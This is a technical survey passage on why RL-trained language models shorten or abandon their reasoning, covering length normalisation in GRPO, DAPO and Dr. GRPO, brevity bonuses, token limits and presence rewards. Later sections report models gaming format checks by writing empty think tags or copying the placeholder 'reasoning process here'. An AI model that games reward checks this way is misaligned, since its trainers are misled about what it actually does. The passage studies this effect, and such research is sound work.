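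The *Thinkless* reward differs from a pure accuracy-only reward because it favours brevity, giving 1 for a short correct answer, $1-\gamma$ for a long correct answer and −1 for any wrong answer. Thinking therefore gets a higher average reward only if $q_T(1-\gamma/2) > q_N$, where $q_T$ and $q_N$ are the accuracies with and without thinking. After fine-tuning on the largest of three datasets that Fang and colleagues compared, the model scored 83.6% with thinking and 72.8% without on MATH-500, so the reward would favour short answers if $\gamma$ exceeded 0.26. On the school-level problems of GSM8K, where the scores were 82.5% and 82.0%, a $\gamma$ of just over 0.01 would be enough. On AIME 2024, where the scores were 30.7% and 8.0%, no $\gamma$ below 1 would be enough.

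The bonus doesn't fully explain the collapse either. When Fang and colleagues kept the same reward but gave the mode token a fixed weight, a remedy they call DeGRPO, the share of long responses rose at first and declined only later. The weighting apparently affected whether that share initially rose or fell.

The second run's reward is closer to accuracy-only. In *AdaThinking-E*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions about document images, such as which department issued a memo or what a chart implies. They fine-tuned the model on both a thinking and a direct response to every training question. A response earns 1 for a correct answer and 1 for a valid format, and the format allows an empty trace, so neither term favours a mode. With plain GRPO, the model soon answered every question directly, however complex.

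Wang and colleagues attribute this to the uniform split of credit, which gives each token of a short response a larger share of the reward. DAPO, the variant of GRPO that Yu, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *DAPO* (2025), weights all tokens equally regardless of response length. Wang and colleagues think this reduces the bias towards short responses but still fails to separate the choice of mode from the writing of the answer.

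Two other details of the experiment suggest simpler causes. The fine-tuned model already rarely thought before reinforcement learning, doing so on 9.2% of the questions in ChartQA, a fairly easy chart benchmark, and 10.4% in OCR-Reasoning, a harder one. Thinking also added little accuracy on most of the benchmarks, at least in the finished AdaThinking-E model, which was trained differently and could be forced into either mode.

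| Benchmark | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, thinking | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoVQA | 82.8 | 80.8 | −2.0 |
| DocVQA | 96.3 | 95.1 | −1.2 |
| TextVQA | 84.9 | 84.5 | −0.4 |
| ChartQA | 88.4 | 88.5 | +0.1 |
| OCR-Bench | 86.9 | 87.3 | +0.4 |
| CharXiv, descriptive questions | 82.6 | 83.3 | +0.7 |
| CharXiv, reasoning questions | 55.2 | 56.2 | +1.0 |
| OCR-Reasoning | 21.7 | 26.1 | +4.4 |

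The training data drew heavily on datasets for extracting information from documents, like those in the first three rows. If the gaps during plain GRPO were similar, the reward alone could have removed thinking, even without length normalisation.

An ablation shows how much the starting point can matter. AdaThinking-E trains the mode token with a separate reward, which first favours indecision between the modes (high entropy) and later favours confidence (low entropy). When Wang and colleagues rewarded confidence from the start, thinking fell to 0% on both ChartQA and OCR-Reasoning. A model that already thinks only a tenth of the time can most easily become confident by never thinking. Accuracy on ChartQA was 87.8%, compared with 87.6% before reinforcement learning, but on OCR-Reasoning it fell from 21.6% to 18.7%. When they rewarded indecision throughout, the model thought on 48% of the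 OCR-Reasoning questions and scored 23.7%.

Wang and colleagues also warn that a single lucky direct answer can push an update towards direct answering, as in the earlier group with seven thinking responses and one direct one. In their example, 13 of 15 thinking responses are correct, and so is the only direct response. With mean-centred advantages, the thinking tokens receive −0.125 in total and the direct token +0.125. This is noise that tends to cancel across groups. If direct answers are right 80% of the time, the direct response is wrong in one such group out of five, and the thinking tokens then receive +0.8125. The average is $0.8 \times (-0.125) + 0.2 \times 0.8125 = +0.0625$, which correctly favours thinking. Small samples can still push a model into one mode by chance, especially when the true gap in accuracy is close to zero.

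### Unequal weights change the speed

We can test the credit-per-token explanation by adding length normalisation to the earlier model, in which $\theta$ sets the probability $p$ of thinking. We assume that all thinking responses have $L_T$ tokens and all direct ones have $L_N$, so the mode token has a weight of $1/L_T$ in a thinking response and $1/L_N$ in a direct one. We also assume mean-centred advantages, large groups and no clipping.

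Subtracting the average reward leaves a thinking response with an average advantage of $(1-p)(q_T-q_N)$ and a direct response with one of $-p(q_T-q_N)$. Multiplying these by the weights and averaging over both modes as before gives the expected update

$$p(1-p)(q_T-q_N)\left[\frac{1-p}{L_T}+\frac{p}{L_N}\right].$$

Length normalisation reduces the bracket from 1 to a small value that is always positive, so the accuracy gap still determines the direction. A short correct answer gets more credit per token, but a short wrong answer also gets more blame per token, which Wang and colleagues' explanation omits.

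The weights do make the model move faster towards direct answers than towards thinking. With $L_T = 4{,}000$ and $L_N = 400$, the bracket is 0.002275 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.000475 at $p = 0.1$. For gaps of equal size and opposite sign, a model that thinks 10% of the time therefore initially moves towards thinking about 4.8 times more slowly than a model that thinks 90% of the time moves towards direct answers. This is because the rarer mode has the larger advantages, and when that mode is thinking, its tokens also have the smaller weight. Integrating the formula shows that going from 10% thinking to 50% takes about 2.8 times as many steps as going from 90% to 50%.

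The result holds for realistic group sizes. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, shows that including a response in the average it is compared with only multiplies the expected update by $1-1/B$ for $B$ independent responses, or 7/8 for a group of eight. For a single question, dividing by the group's standard deviation also only multiplies the expected update by a positive number. Clipping slows the return of a rare mode further. Yu and colleagues point out that, with the usual bound of 0.2, the objective doesn't reward raising a token's probability from 1% to above 1.2% on one batch of samples. At that rate, a mode needs about 22 batches to get from 1% to 50%.

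### When wrong responses are longer

The calculation also assumes that length is unrelated to correctness within each mode. In *DAPO*'s setting and many others, a model that can't solve a problem keeps trying until it runs out of tokens. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong responses tended to be longer than correct ones when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), accuracy across 16,384 responses fell from 92% for the shortest tenth to 14% for those that reached the token limit, though this is partly because harder questions get longer responses.

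Suppose half of the responses think, and that thinking is right 60% of the time and answering directly 50%. Correct thinking responses have 3,000 tokens and wrong ones 5,000, while correct direct responses have 300 and wrong ones 500. The average reward is 0.55, so a correct response has an advantage of +0.45 and a wrong one −0.55. The average weighted advantages of the two mode tokens are

$$\text{thinking: } \frac{0.6 \times 0.45}{3{,}000} - \frac{0.4 \times 0.55}{5{,}000} = +0.000046,$$

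$$\text{direct: } \frac{0.5 \times 0.45}{300} - \frac{0.5 \times 0.55}{500} = +0.000200.$$

Both tokens get an upward push because correct responses carry more weight than wrong ones in each mode. The push on the direct token is over four times as large, so the model moves away from thinking even though thinking is ten points more accurate. If every thinking response had 4,000 tokens and every direct one 400, the same accuracies would move the model towards thinking. With the original unequal lengths, thinking would have to be about 21 points more accurate for the model not to move away from it.

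This could explain why the two runs by Fang and colleagues began in opposite directions, since a fixed weight on the mode token removes the effect. It might also help explain the phone-navigation result in *Think or Not?*, where empty traces became more common even though thinking raised accuracy. Neither paper tests this explanation.

The same imbalance makes a collapse harder to undo. If all eight responses to a question use the same mode, their effects on the mode token would cancel under equal weights. With length-dependent weights, they may not. For example, if six direct responses are correct with 300 tokens each and two are wrong with 500 each, the weighted advantages add up to $6 \times 0.577/300 - 2 \times 1.732/500 = +0.0046$. The update therefore strengthens the direct token even though the group has no thinking responses to compare with. Eight thinking responses with the same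 rewards but ten times the length would strengthen the thinking token by a tenth of that amount.

Schwab proves more generally that the length-normalised update still raises accuracy, to first order, if all correct responses share one length and all wrong ones share another. Accuracy can fall to first order only if lengths vary among responses with the same outcome, as they do when a model has two modes. In Schwab's smallest example, a policy fails 10% of the time after 100 steps, succeeds 80% of the time after 100 steps and succeeds 10% of the time after a single step. Length normalisation raises the probability of the quick success but lowers that of the slow success by more, so failures also become more likely. This happens only when the lengths differ by a factor of more than about 33. In a simulated training run, length normalisation first lowered the average reward, but the policy later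 recovered and overtook one trained without it.

### Easy questions count for more

Length normalisation can also change whether thinking increases or decreases when a model doesn't distinguish well between questions and has one overall tendency to think. Hard questions get longer responses in both modes, so normalisation gives them less influence on that tendency. In the earlier example, with gaps of −0.02 on easy questions and +0.39 on hard ones, thinking increased if at least 5% of the questions were hard. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* measured Qwen3-8B's response lengths on MATH500 and AIME24. If the easy questions have the MATH500 lengths and the hard ones have the AIME24 lengths, an easy question has about 4.2 times the weight of a hard one at $p = 0.9$, and thinking increases only if at least 18% of the questions are hard.

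Some alternatives to GRPO compare each response with the average for the whole batch, which can cause the opposite error. Schwab gives an example in which three quarters of the tasks always succeed. On the rest, a one-step action succeeds half the time and a ten-step action a quarter of the time. Both are below the batch average of 84%, so their advantages are negative on average, but the ten-step action's advantage gets only a tenth of the weight. The update then favours the longer and less accurate action. GRPO avoids this because it compares responses to the same question.

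### Brevity bonuses and token limits

The remaining ways to reverse the direction change what the responses earn. A brevity bonus in the reward, like the one in *Thinkless*, simply shrinks the gap in expected reward between thinking and answering directly. Xu and colleagues instead add a small bonus $\delta$ to the advantage of correct short responses, after GRPO has subtracted the average. Length normalisation then makes the bonus count for more. Thinking increases only if

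$$(q_T-q_N)\left[p + (1-p)\frac{L_N}{L_T}\right] > q_N\,\delta,$$

whereas with equal weights the bracket would be 1. If thinking responses are ten times as long, the bracket is 0.55 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.19 at $p = 0.1$. The bonus therefore counts almost twice as much when the modes are equally common and over five times as much when thinking is rare. This fits the paper's own ablation, in which Xu and colleagues weighted responses by $1/L^\beta$. With $\beta$ near 1, as in GRPO, the model used the no-thinking mode more, and with $\beta$ near 0 it thought more. A value of 0.4 gave the best balance between accuracy and cost.

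Length penalties can also become unstable. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes how, when a group's responses are nearly identical apart from length, dividing by the standard deviation turns a small penalty into a large push towards zero length. Penalising the length of wrong responses causes a slower decline, but over thousands of steps it can lead the model to stop reasoning entirely.

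A learned reward can unintentionally favour shorter responses. The scoring model in *Unlocking the Critic* gave longer responses lower scores even when the outcome was the same. Training on its scores shortened responses by 35%, while training on scores fully corrected for length lengthened them by 34%.

Token limits reduce the accuracy advantage of thinking by turning sound but unfinished reasoning into wrong answers. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* reports 93% accuracy on MATH500 with thinking and 83% without, so thinking becomes the less accurate mode once the limit cuts off 11% of the thinking responses that would have been correct. On AIME24, where the accuracies are 63% and 24%, the limit would have to cut off 62% of them. Length normalisation softens this effect, because the responses that hit the limit are the longest and get the least weight.

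Yu and colleagues tested how truncation affects accuracy when training Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics. Their first GRPO run, which penalised truncated responses, reached 30% on AIME 2024. Leaving truncated responses out of the loss raised this to 36% and made training more stable. They later added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly up to the limit of 20,480. This improved accuracy further, but it means the reward no longer depends on accuracy alone. The model had only one mode, so the experiment doesn't show how truncation affects the choice between two. Leaving truncated responses out of the loss should favour thinking, perhaps too much, since a trace that never finishes then isn't penalised.

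### Three ways to average the loss

The direct way to remove the unequal weights is to change how the loss averages over tokens. Yu and colleagues divide by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has the same weight. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, divide by a constant, such as the maximum response length, and stop dividing advantages by the standard deviation. They call this method Dr. GRPO.

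| Method | Divides the loss by | Weight of the mode token | Hard questions needed for thinking to increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | each response's own length | lower in longer responses | 18% |
| DAPO | all tokens in the group | equal within a group, lower in groups with long responses | 12% |
| Dr. GRPO | a constant | equal everywhere | 5% |

The last column continues the example with easy and hard questions and leaves out the effect of the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, where the gap is usually small. The extra weight seems modest. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports a simulation of 6,000 questions in which those with success rates below 10% or above 90% received 17.0% of the total update under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr.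 GRPO.

In models with a single mode, length normalisation has often made responses longer. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Responses lengthened under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO as the reward rose, but under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had levelled off. Wrong responses ended up much shorter under Dr. GRPO than under GRPO. Yu and colleagues saw a similar growth in length under GRPO and blamed it on long, repetitive responses that received too little penalty per token. Weighting all tokens equally made the growth steadier but raised the AIME score only from 41% to 42%.

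Length normalisation favours short responses among correct ones and long responses among wrong ones, because a long wrong response spreads its penalty over more tokens. To separate the two effects, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compares training on correct responses alone with training on both kinds, and finds that training on both produces longer outputs. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias should therefore shorten responses when accuracy is high and lengthen them when it is low. It adds that the two effects roughly balance in GRPO, and that the bias is stronger in GSPO, a related algorithm in which correct responses dominate the update.

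A hybrid model trained mostly on questions it already answers well is therefore most likely to lose its thinking mode through length normalisation. Weighting all tokens equally would remove that pressure, but the model could still collapse for other reasons. The AdaThinking-E run that rewarded confidence from the start averaged its loss over all tokens, as DAPO does, and still ended with no thinking.

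## Training runs in which models gave up reasoning

The hybrid models in *Thinkless* and AdaThinking-E had been trained on direct answers before they stopped thinking. Other models began by reasoning on every question, because of earlier training or because the prompt asked for it, and still ended up with short or meaningless traces. Two of the research teams suggest that training finds the strategy that uses the fewest tokens. But their rewards did not penalize token use, so something else must push the models toward less reasoning. The runs used different algorithms, data and settings, which helps to narrow down the cause.

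### An audio model that halved its reasoning

Step-Audio-R1, from the Chinese company StepFun, answers questions about speech, music and other sounds. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (*Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report*, 2025) first fine-tuned it to write a reasoning trace, then trained it with reinforcement learning. On audio questions, a correct answer earned 0.8 and including any reasoning earned another 0.2. They also trained a version without the reward for reasoning.

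Without the reasoning reward, the traces shrank from about 3,000 tokens to under 1,500 by iteration 60, mostly after iteration 30. With it, they stayed between 2,300 and 2,800 tokens in the later iterations. Both versions reached a similar reward in training. On MMAU, a benchmark of questions about sounds, the model scored 77.7% with the reasoning reward and 76.5% without it. If this was the common 1,000-question edition of MMAU, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

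Tian and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning "naturally gravitates toward the most token-efficient strategy". Their own settings exclude several ways in which training could have penalised length by accident. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of a group average. Two PPO settings can weaken the link between an early token and a reward that arrives at the end. One is the discount factor $\gamma$. The other, $\lambda$, limits how far an unexpected result reaches back. At $\lambda = 0.95$, for example, it counts for only 0.6% as much 100 tokens earlier. Tian and colleagues set both to 1, which makes the advantage of token $t$

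$$A_t = R - V_t,$$

where $R$ is the final reward and $V_t$ is the network's prediction just before that token. At the start of a response the prediction depends only on the question. The token that opens a long trace therefore gets the same credit for a correct answer as the token that opens a direct one.

They also switched off the penalty for moving away from the original model, so that penalty can't have lengthened or shortened the traces. Responses were limited to 10,240 tokens, over three times the initial average, so truncation was probably rare. Length normalisation remains a possible cause, because PPO can average its loss over tokens in the same ways as GRPO.

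The 0.2 bonus was the same for every non-empty trace, so it gave no direct incentive to write 2,500 tokens instead of 1,000. It only made empty traces less attractive. With the bonus, skipping reasoning would earn a higher expected reward only on questions where direct answers were more than 25 percentage points more accurate. If that was enough to keep the average trace length up, the decline without the bonus probably came from a growing share of responses with no trace. A model that skips reasoning half the time and otherwise writes 3,000 tokens would average 1,500. Step-Audio-R1 had already been trained on examples that skipped reasoning, since only 10% of the audio examples in its initial fine-tuning data contained reasoning and the developers put an empty think block in front of the rest.

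Skipping reasoning may have lowered accuracy only slightly on many audio questions. StepFun's previous model, Step-Audio 2, hadn't had this reasoning training and still scored 78.0% on MMAU, slightly more than Step-Audio-R1. But on Big Bench Audio, which tests multi-step logic in spoken questions, Step-Audio-R1 scored 98.7% and Step-Audio 2 scored 59.1%. For reinforcement learning, the developers kept moderately hard questions, which the model had answered correctly in three to six of eight attempts. However, an audio question can be hard because the model misses a detail in the sound, and a longer reasoning trace doesn't recover it.

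In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller audio model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, with GRPO on about 40,000 questions about sounds. In the comparison run they call accuracy-only, the model's reasoning shrank even further, to almost nothing. That run included a format reward, but it only checked for the think and answer tags. StepFun's bonus required reasoning to be present, which may be why it worked better, although the two models and algorithms differ too much for a firm comparison.

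### Yes-or-no judgements at Netflix

A second detailed case comes from recommender systems. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied four yes-or-no judgements on Netflix data. One is whether a user's query contains sensitive content, and another is whether a generated reply does. The other two are whether the reply's text properly addresses the query and whether the recommended title does. Human annotators labelled the data using Netflix's guidelines, which leave room for disagreement.

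They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is strong at mathematics, with Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is weaker. Before training, they tested both models with and without a request for written reasoning. They then trained the models to reason before answering, with a reward of 1 if the final label was right and 0 otherwise. Training lasted 400 steps, each using 64 questions with eight responses per question. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) over the "yes" and "no" labels.

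| Task | Model | Untrained, direct | Untrained, reasoning | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query Sensitivity | Qwen | 0.748 | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.758 | 0.762 |
| Query Sensitivity | Mistral | 0.707 | 0.724 | 0.765 | 0.781 | 0.802 |
| Response Sensitivity | Qwen | 0.561 | 0.520 | 0.493 | 0.498 | 0.504 |
| Response Sensitivity | Mistral | 0.555 | 0.646 | 0.672 | 0.688 | 0.705 |
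| Response Quality, text | Qwen | 0.458 | 0.512 | 0.558 | 0.561 | 0.565 |
| Response Quality, text | Mistral | 0.402 | 0.465 | 0.490 | 0.505 | 0.520 |
| Response Quality, title | Qwen | 0.544 | 0.539 | 0.519 | 0.522 | 0.526 |
| Response Quality, title | Mistral | 0.505 | 0.518 | 0.535 | 0.542 | 0.550 |

Mistral improved on all four tasks, while Qwen improved on one and got worse on three. Under GRPO, Qwen's responses also shrank from about 300 tokens to 170 on Query Sensitivity and from about 280 to 150 on title quality, with a sharp drop after roughly 70 steps. Dong and colleagues call this reasoning collapse. They report lengths only for Qwen, so we can't tell whether Mistral kept its reasoning as its scores improved.

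In seven of the eight combinations of task and model, GRPO raised the score where reasoning had helped before training and lowered it where reasoning had hurt. The exception is Qwen on Query Sensitivity, where reasoning had raised the score by 0.057, but training shortened the reasoning and removed almost all of that gain.

Dong and colleagues reply that the initial gap doesn't matter because direct answering improves faster during training than reasoning does, and eventually earns as much reward or more. This is plausible because a direct answer is little more than the word "yes" or "no", so each update acts on the decision itself, whereas a reasoned answer also depends on hundreds of earlier tokens. The timing also fits, since the lengths dropped only after about 70 steps.

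The final score is harder to reconcile with this reply. If direct answers had overtaken reasoned ones, the trained model should have scored above 0.805, but it scored 0.749, practically the same as the untrained model answering directly. Dong and colleagues also reported results from the checkpoint with the best validation score, and one would expect a checkpoint from before the collapse to score higher than 0.749.

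Part of the explanation may be that the reward counts correct answers, while the reported score, macro-F1, gives the rarer label as much weight as the common one. In a later run with a length bonus, Qwen reached a macro-F1 of 0.851 on Query Sensitivity with 90.6% of answers correct. The two measures can differ this much only if one label is considerably rarer than the other. If the two kinds of error were about equally common, the rarer label would make up about a fifth of the queries. The invented example below assumes 1,000 queries, of which 200 are sensitive.

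| | Sensitive queries flagged | Harmless queries flagged | Correct answers | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 95 of 200 | 33 of 800 | 862 | 0.748 |
| Reasoned answers | 160 of 200 | 98 of 800 | 862 | 0.805 |

These counts reproduce both of Qwen's untrained scores with the same number of correct answers in each case. Reasoning could therefore have made the model better at judging sensitive queries without earning it any extra reward, and training would then not favour reasoning despite the substantial gap in macro-F1. The real counts may differ, but a gap in macro-F1 doesn't establish a gap in accuracy.

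Several other causes are unlikely. The length limit was 8,192 tokens, far above the 300 that Qwen typically wrote. GRPO doesn't discount later rewards. The runs also kept the penalty for moving away from the original model, which would have slowed the collapse because that model reasoned. Dr. GRPO, which drops length normalisation, recovered only 0.009 of the 0.056 that Qwen lost on Query Sensitivity. GSPO, which works on whole responses instead of tokens, recovered 0.013. Length normalisation therefore explains little of the lost score. It may still have shortened the traces, since there are no trace lengths for Dr. GRPO or GSPO to compare.

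### Questions that leave little to work out

In some tasks, the input already contains most of the working. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained small models to read five candidate solutions to a maths problem and give a final answer. They used GRPO on Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.05.

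The prompt asked for reasoning, but responses shortened quickly at all three sizes. The think block often just repeated the placeholder from the instructions, "reasoning process here", which satisfies a format check without any reasoning. Qi and colleagues also trained a variant that answered without a think block, and it was only slightly less accurate.

They suggest that detailed reasoning is less useful when the model can already see several solutions. Their error analysis supports this. The 3-billion-parameter model answered 93.3% of the GSM8K problems correctly, and in 87.7% of all cases it did so by copying a correct answer from the candidates. But it had learned to do more than count votes, since it scored 76.8% on the harder MATH problems, compared with 68.2% for a majority vote. It could choose between worked solutions without writing anything first, much as the model in Hanna and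 Corrado's test could add large numbers directly once the prompt included the intermediate sums.

Image questions can also require little reasoning. In *LMM-R1*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model once on 65,000 questions about images and once on 40,000 maths problems in text. Both runs used PPO with rewards for accuracy and for think tags.

| Training data | Response length | MATH500 | GPQA | Average of five image benchmarks |
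|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.4% | 30.3% | 36.1% |
| Image questions | about 150 → under 80 tokens | 61.8% | 27.3% | 38.7% |
| Text maths | about 600 → over 800 tokens | 65.4% | 36.9% | 39.4% |

After 120 steps of training on image questions, the model mostly named what it saw and then answered, with very little reasoning. It became more accurate on images but somewhat less accurate on text problems. Training on text maths made its responses longer instead. The model, the algorithm and the kind of reward were the same in both cases, so the shortening must depend at least partly on the data. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the image questions being simpler and relying more on perception than reasoning.

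The starting point also mattered. When the model trained on text maths was then trained on the image questions, its responses settled at 200 to 250 tokens instead of falling below 80. It averaged 41.0% on the image benchmarks, higher than either of the other two models, so longer reasoning was at least compatible with higher accuracy on images. The model trained directly on image questions may never have sampled reasoning good enough to be worth reinforcing.

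Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025) varied the difficulty of training problems within one geometry dataset in *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*. When they trained the model only on problems it solved in at least three quarters of its attempts, its responses became shorter and its accuracy improved. Training only on problems it solved in at most a quarter of its attempts made its responses much longer but improved accuracy little. In a separate test, rewarding longer or shorter correct responses changed length a lot but accuracy only slightly.

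Xiao and colleagues attribute the effect of difficulty to length normalisation. It favours short responses among correct ones, and easy data produce mostly correct responses. As with the hybrid models, this explanation requires length to be linked to correctness, for instance if wrong attempts at easy problems tend to be longer. The reward could then favour shorter responses on easy data even without length normalisation.

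### Game agents that learned a fixed choice

Reasoning can also become unnecessary because the model learns the answers to its training questions. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to play simple games. They rewarded the models for results in the game and applied a penalty of 0.1 when a response lacked the required think and answer tags. In Bandit, the model chooses once between two options named after professions, such as "Teacher" and "Engineer", one of which is riskier but gives higher rewards. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes to target positions over several turns. The prompts asked for reasoning before each action, but the models increasingly acted without reasoning first.

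| Game | Tokens at the start | After 100 steps | After 200 steps | No-thinking variant after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 66 | 26 | 18 | 12 |
| Bandit with reversed payoffs | 69 | 34 | 31 | 13 |
| Sokoban | 307 | 105 | 90 | 60 |

These numbers are meant to be the length of the think block, but they aren't zero for the no-thinking variant, so they probably include some text that every response needs. Subtracting the no-thinking lengths at the same step leaves about 5 tokens of reasoning in Bandit and 30 in Sokoban, roughly a tenth of the initial amounts.

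In Sokoban, the traces could have shrunk because reasoning made little difference to accuracy. The agent succeeded in 21.5% of games with reasoning and 20.7% without it. On a version with unfamiliar symbols, it did better without reasoning, succeeding in 26.2% of games compared with 18.8%. This explanation doesn't fit Bandit, where the traces shrank just as much even though the agent scored 100% with reasoning and 81% without it.

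The Bandit scores come from a pair of professions the model didn't see in training. It always trained on the same pair, so it could simply learn that "Engineer" pays more. Reasoning about what the names imply helped with new names, but training never rewarded the model for handling new names. Wang and colleagues observed that early responses discussed the meaning of the professions in varied ways, while later ones repeated the same phrases. The model kept more of its reasoning in the reversed version, where the payoffs contradict what the names suggest.

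This resembles Hanna and Corrado's corridor agent, which stopped thinking once it had learned the right move for each position. In both cases, the incentive to reason depends on how much reasoning helps on the current training questions, and that benefit can disappear while reasoning still improves accuracy elsewhere. Wang and colleagues point to the simple actions and to rewards that are the same for coherent reasoning and lucky trial and error. They kept the discount factor at 1, so delay didn't make reasoning less valuable. But they normalised the loss by response length, which may have contributed.

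*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports an extreme case, a GRPO run on a single problem for which a bare final answer often earned the reward. Average response length fell from 511 tokens to 46 in 58 steps, mostly within the first 20. The model also began answering other problems directly, although reasoning was clearly still useful on them. Its accuracy then declined from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH500 and from 39.8% to 25.3% on AMC.

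### What could supply the pressure

*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning lengthened responses even on a set of questions where every response was correct, in both the training and test data. If reinforcement learning generally favored the shortest responses that earn the reward, responses should instead shrink most on questions that the model already answers reliably. Words such as "however" and "wait", which often introduce a second look at the problem, became more common on easy and hard questions alike. GRPO gives all-correct groups an advantage of zero, so the extra length can't have come from training on those questions. The model must have learned to write longer responses on harder questions and carried this over to the easy ones, just as the model trained on one problem carried its short answers over to others.

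The same kind of reward can lengthen or shorten reasoning, depending on the questions. For each run, the table lists which explanations for the shorter traces are unlikely given the run's design.

| Run | Unlikely as the main cause | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Audio questions (Tian and colleagues) | Discounting, a pull towards the original model, GRPO's group comparison | Small accuracy gap, length normalisation |
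| Netflix judgements, Qwen (Dong and colleagues) | Discounting, a pull towards the original model, the token limit | No gap in the reward, direct answers improving faster, length normalisation |
| Choosing among solutions (Qi and colleagues) | Discounting | Working already in the prompt, length normalisation |
| Image questions (Zhang and colleagues) | The model, PPO or the format reward on its own | Small accuracy gap on image questions, weak initial reasoning |
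| Bandit and Sokoban (*RAGEN*) | Discounting | Memorised choices, small accuracy gap, length normalisation |

A small or vanishing accuracy gap on the training questions is the only candidate explanation that fits all five runs, but it is incomplete, because a gap of exactly zero would not favor shorter or longer traces. For traces to shrink steadily, shorter attempts must be slightly more accurate than longer ones on the same question, or the algorithm must add a bias toward short ones.

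Shorter attempts could easily earn slightly higher rewards on average when a question requires only a quick look at an image or a choice between two words. On such questions, a longer trace gives the model more chances to abandon a correct initial answer or to end without an answer that the checker can parse. Even a slight advantage can be enough to train the model to stop reasoning if it favors shorter attempts at every training step.

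Comparing the lengths of correct and wrong responses to the same question, as Zhu and colleagues did for maths, would help to separate the explanations. The comparison would be most useful at the start of a run on audio questions or Netflix judgements, and again just before the traces shrink. If correct responses are shorter, the reward itself favours brevity. If they aren't, the algorithm is the more likely cause, and a rerun with equal weight on every token would test that.

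## Rewards for writing reasoning, and data on which reasoning pays

If reasoning adds little accuracy on the training questions, a developer can reward the model for reasoning anyway, or can change the training so that reasoning helps more. StepFun did both for Step-Audio-R1. Rewards for reasoning are easy to add, but models often earn them by writing text that doesn't help them answer. Choosing better questions and teaching better reasoning address the cause more directly, though there is less evidence for them.

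### A bonus for any trace

Written as a formula, the reward for audio questions in the *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* is

$$R = 0.8 \times \mathbb{1}[\text{answer correct}] + 0.2 \times \mathbb{1}[\text{reasoning present}],$$

where each bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With accuracies $q_T$ when thinking and $q_N$ when answering directly, a thinking response earns $0.8\,q_T + 0.2$ on average and a direct one earns $0.8\,q_N$. This is the source of the 25-point margin, since the direct answer earns more only if

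$$q_N - q_T > \frac{0.2}{0.8} = 0.25.$$

The bonus therefore affects the choice of mode as much as adding 25 points to the accuracy gap would. In the earlier example, thinking lowered accuracy by two points and the gradient at a 90% thinking rate was −0.0018. With this reward, the gradient becomes $0.09 \times (0.8 \times (-0.02) + 0.2) = +0.017$, so training would favour thinking even on questions where it slightly lowers accuracy.

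A much smaller bonus could be just as decisive under GRPO when all responses to a question are correct, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards magnifies small differences between them.

The bonus is also much easier to earn than a correct answer, and models tend to learn easy rewards first. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained small reasoning models on competition maths with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped at first. For a 7-billion-parameter model, halving the weight of the length reward hardly changed how often responses exceeded the limit.

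Because the presence bonus is the same for a trace of any length, it can't stop traces from shrinking to a single line.

### Empty tags

The check for reasoning has to be automated, and it usually covers only the response's structure. *Audio-R1* (2026), for example, gives its format reward if the response has reasoning inside think tags followed by an answer inside answer tags.

Shi, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Visual Reasoning with Iterative Evidence Refinement*, saw a model exploit such a check. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-VL models to answer questions about images. Partway through its reasoning, the model can call up stored features of a relevant part of the image. A correct answer earns 0.6, a valid structure earns 0.3, and a correct answer that used the stored features earns another 0.5. A further reward, weighted 0.2, is partly meant to penalise very short traces.

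When Shi and colleagues removed the penalty for short traces, average response length fell sharply and the model tended to write empty think tags. Its longest responses also became erratic and repetitive. If the format reward had required real reasoning, a direct answer would have needed an accuracy advantage of $0.3/0.6 = 50$ points to earn as much from structure and correctness, twice StepFun's margin. But empty tags earned the 0.3 too, so the margin was zero. Shi and colleagues give no benchmark scores for this run, so we don't know how much accuracy the model lost by skipping the reasoning.

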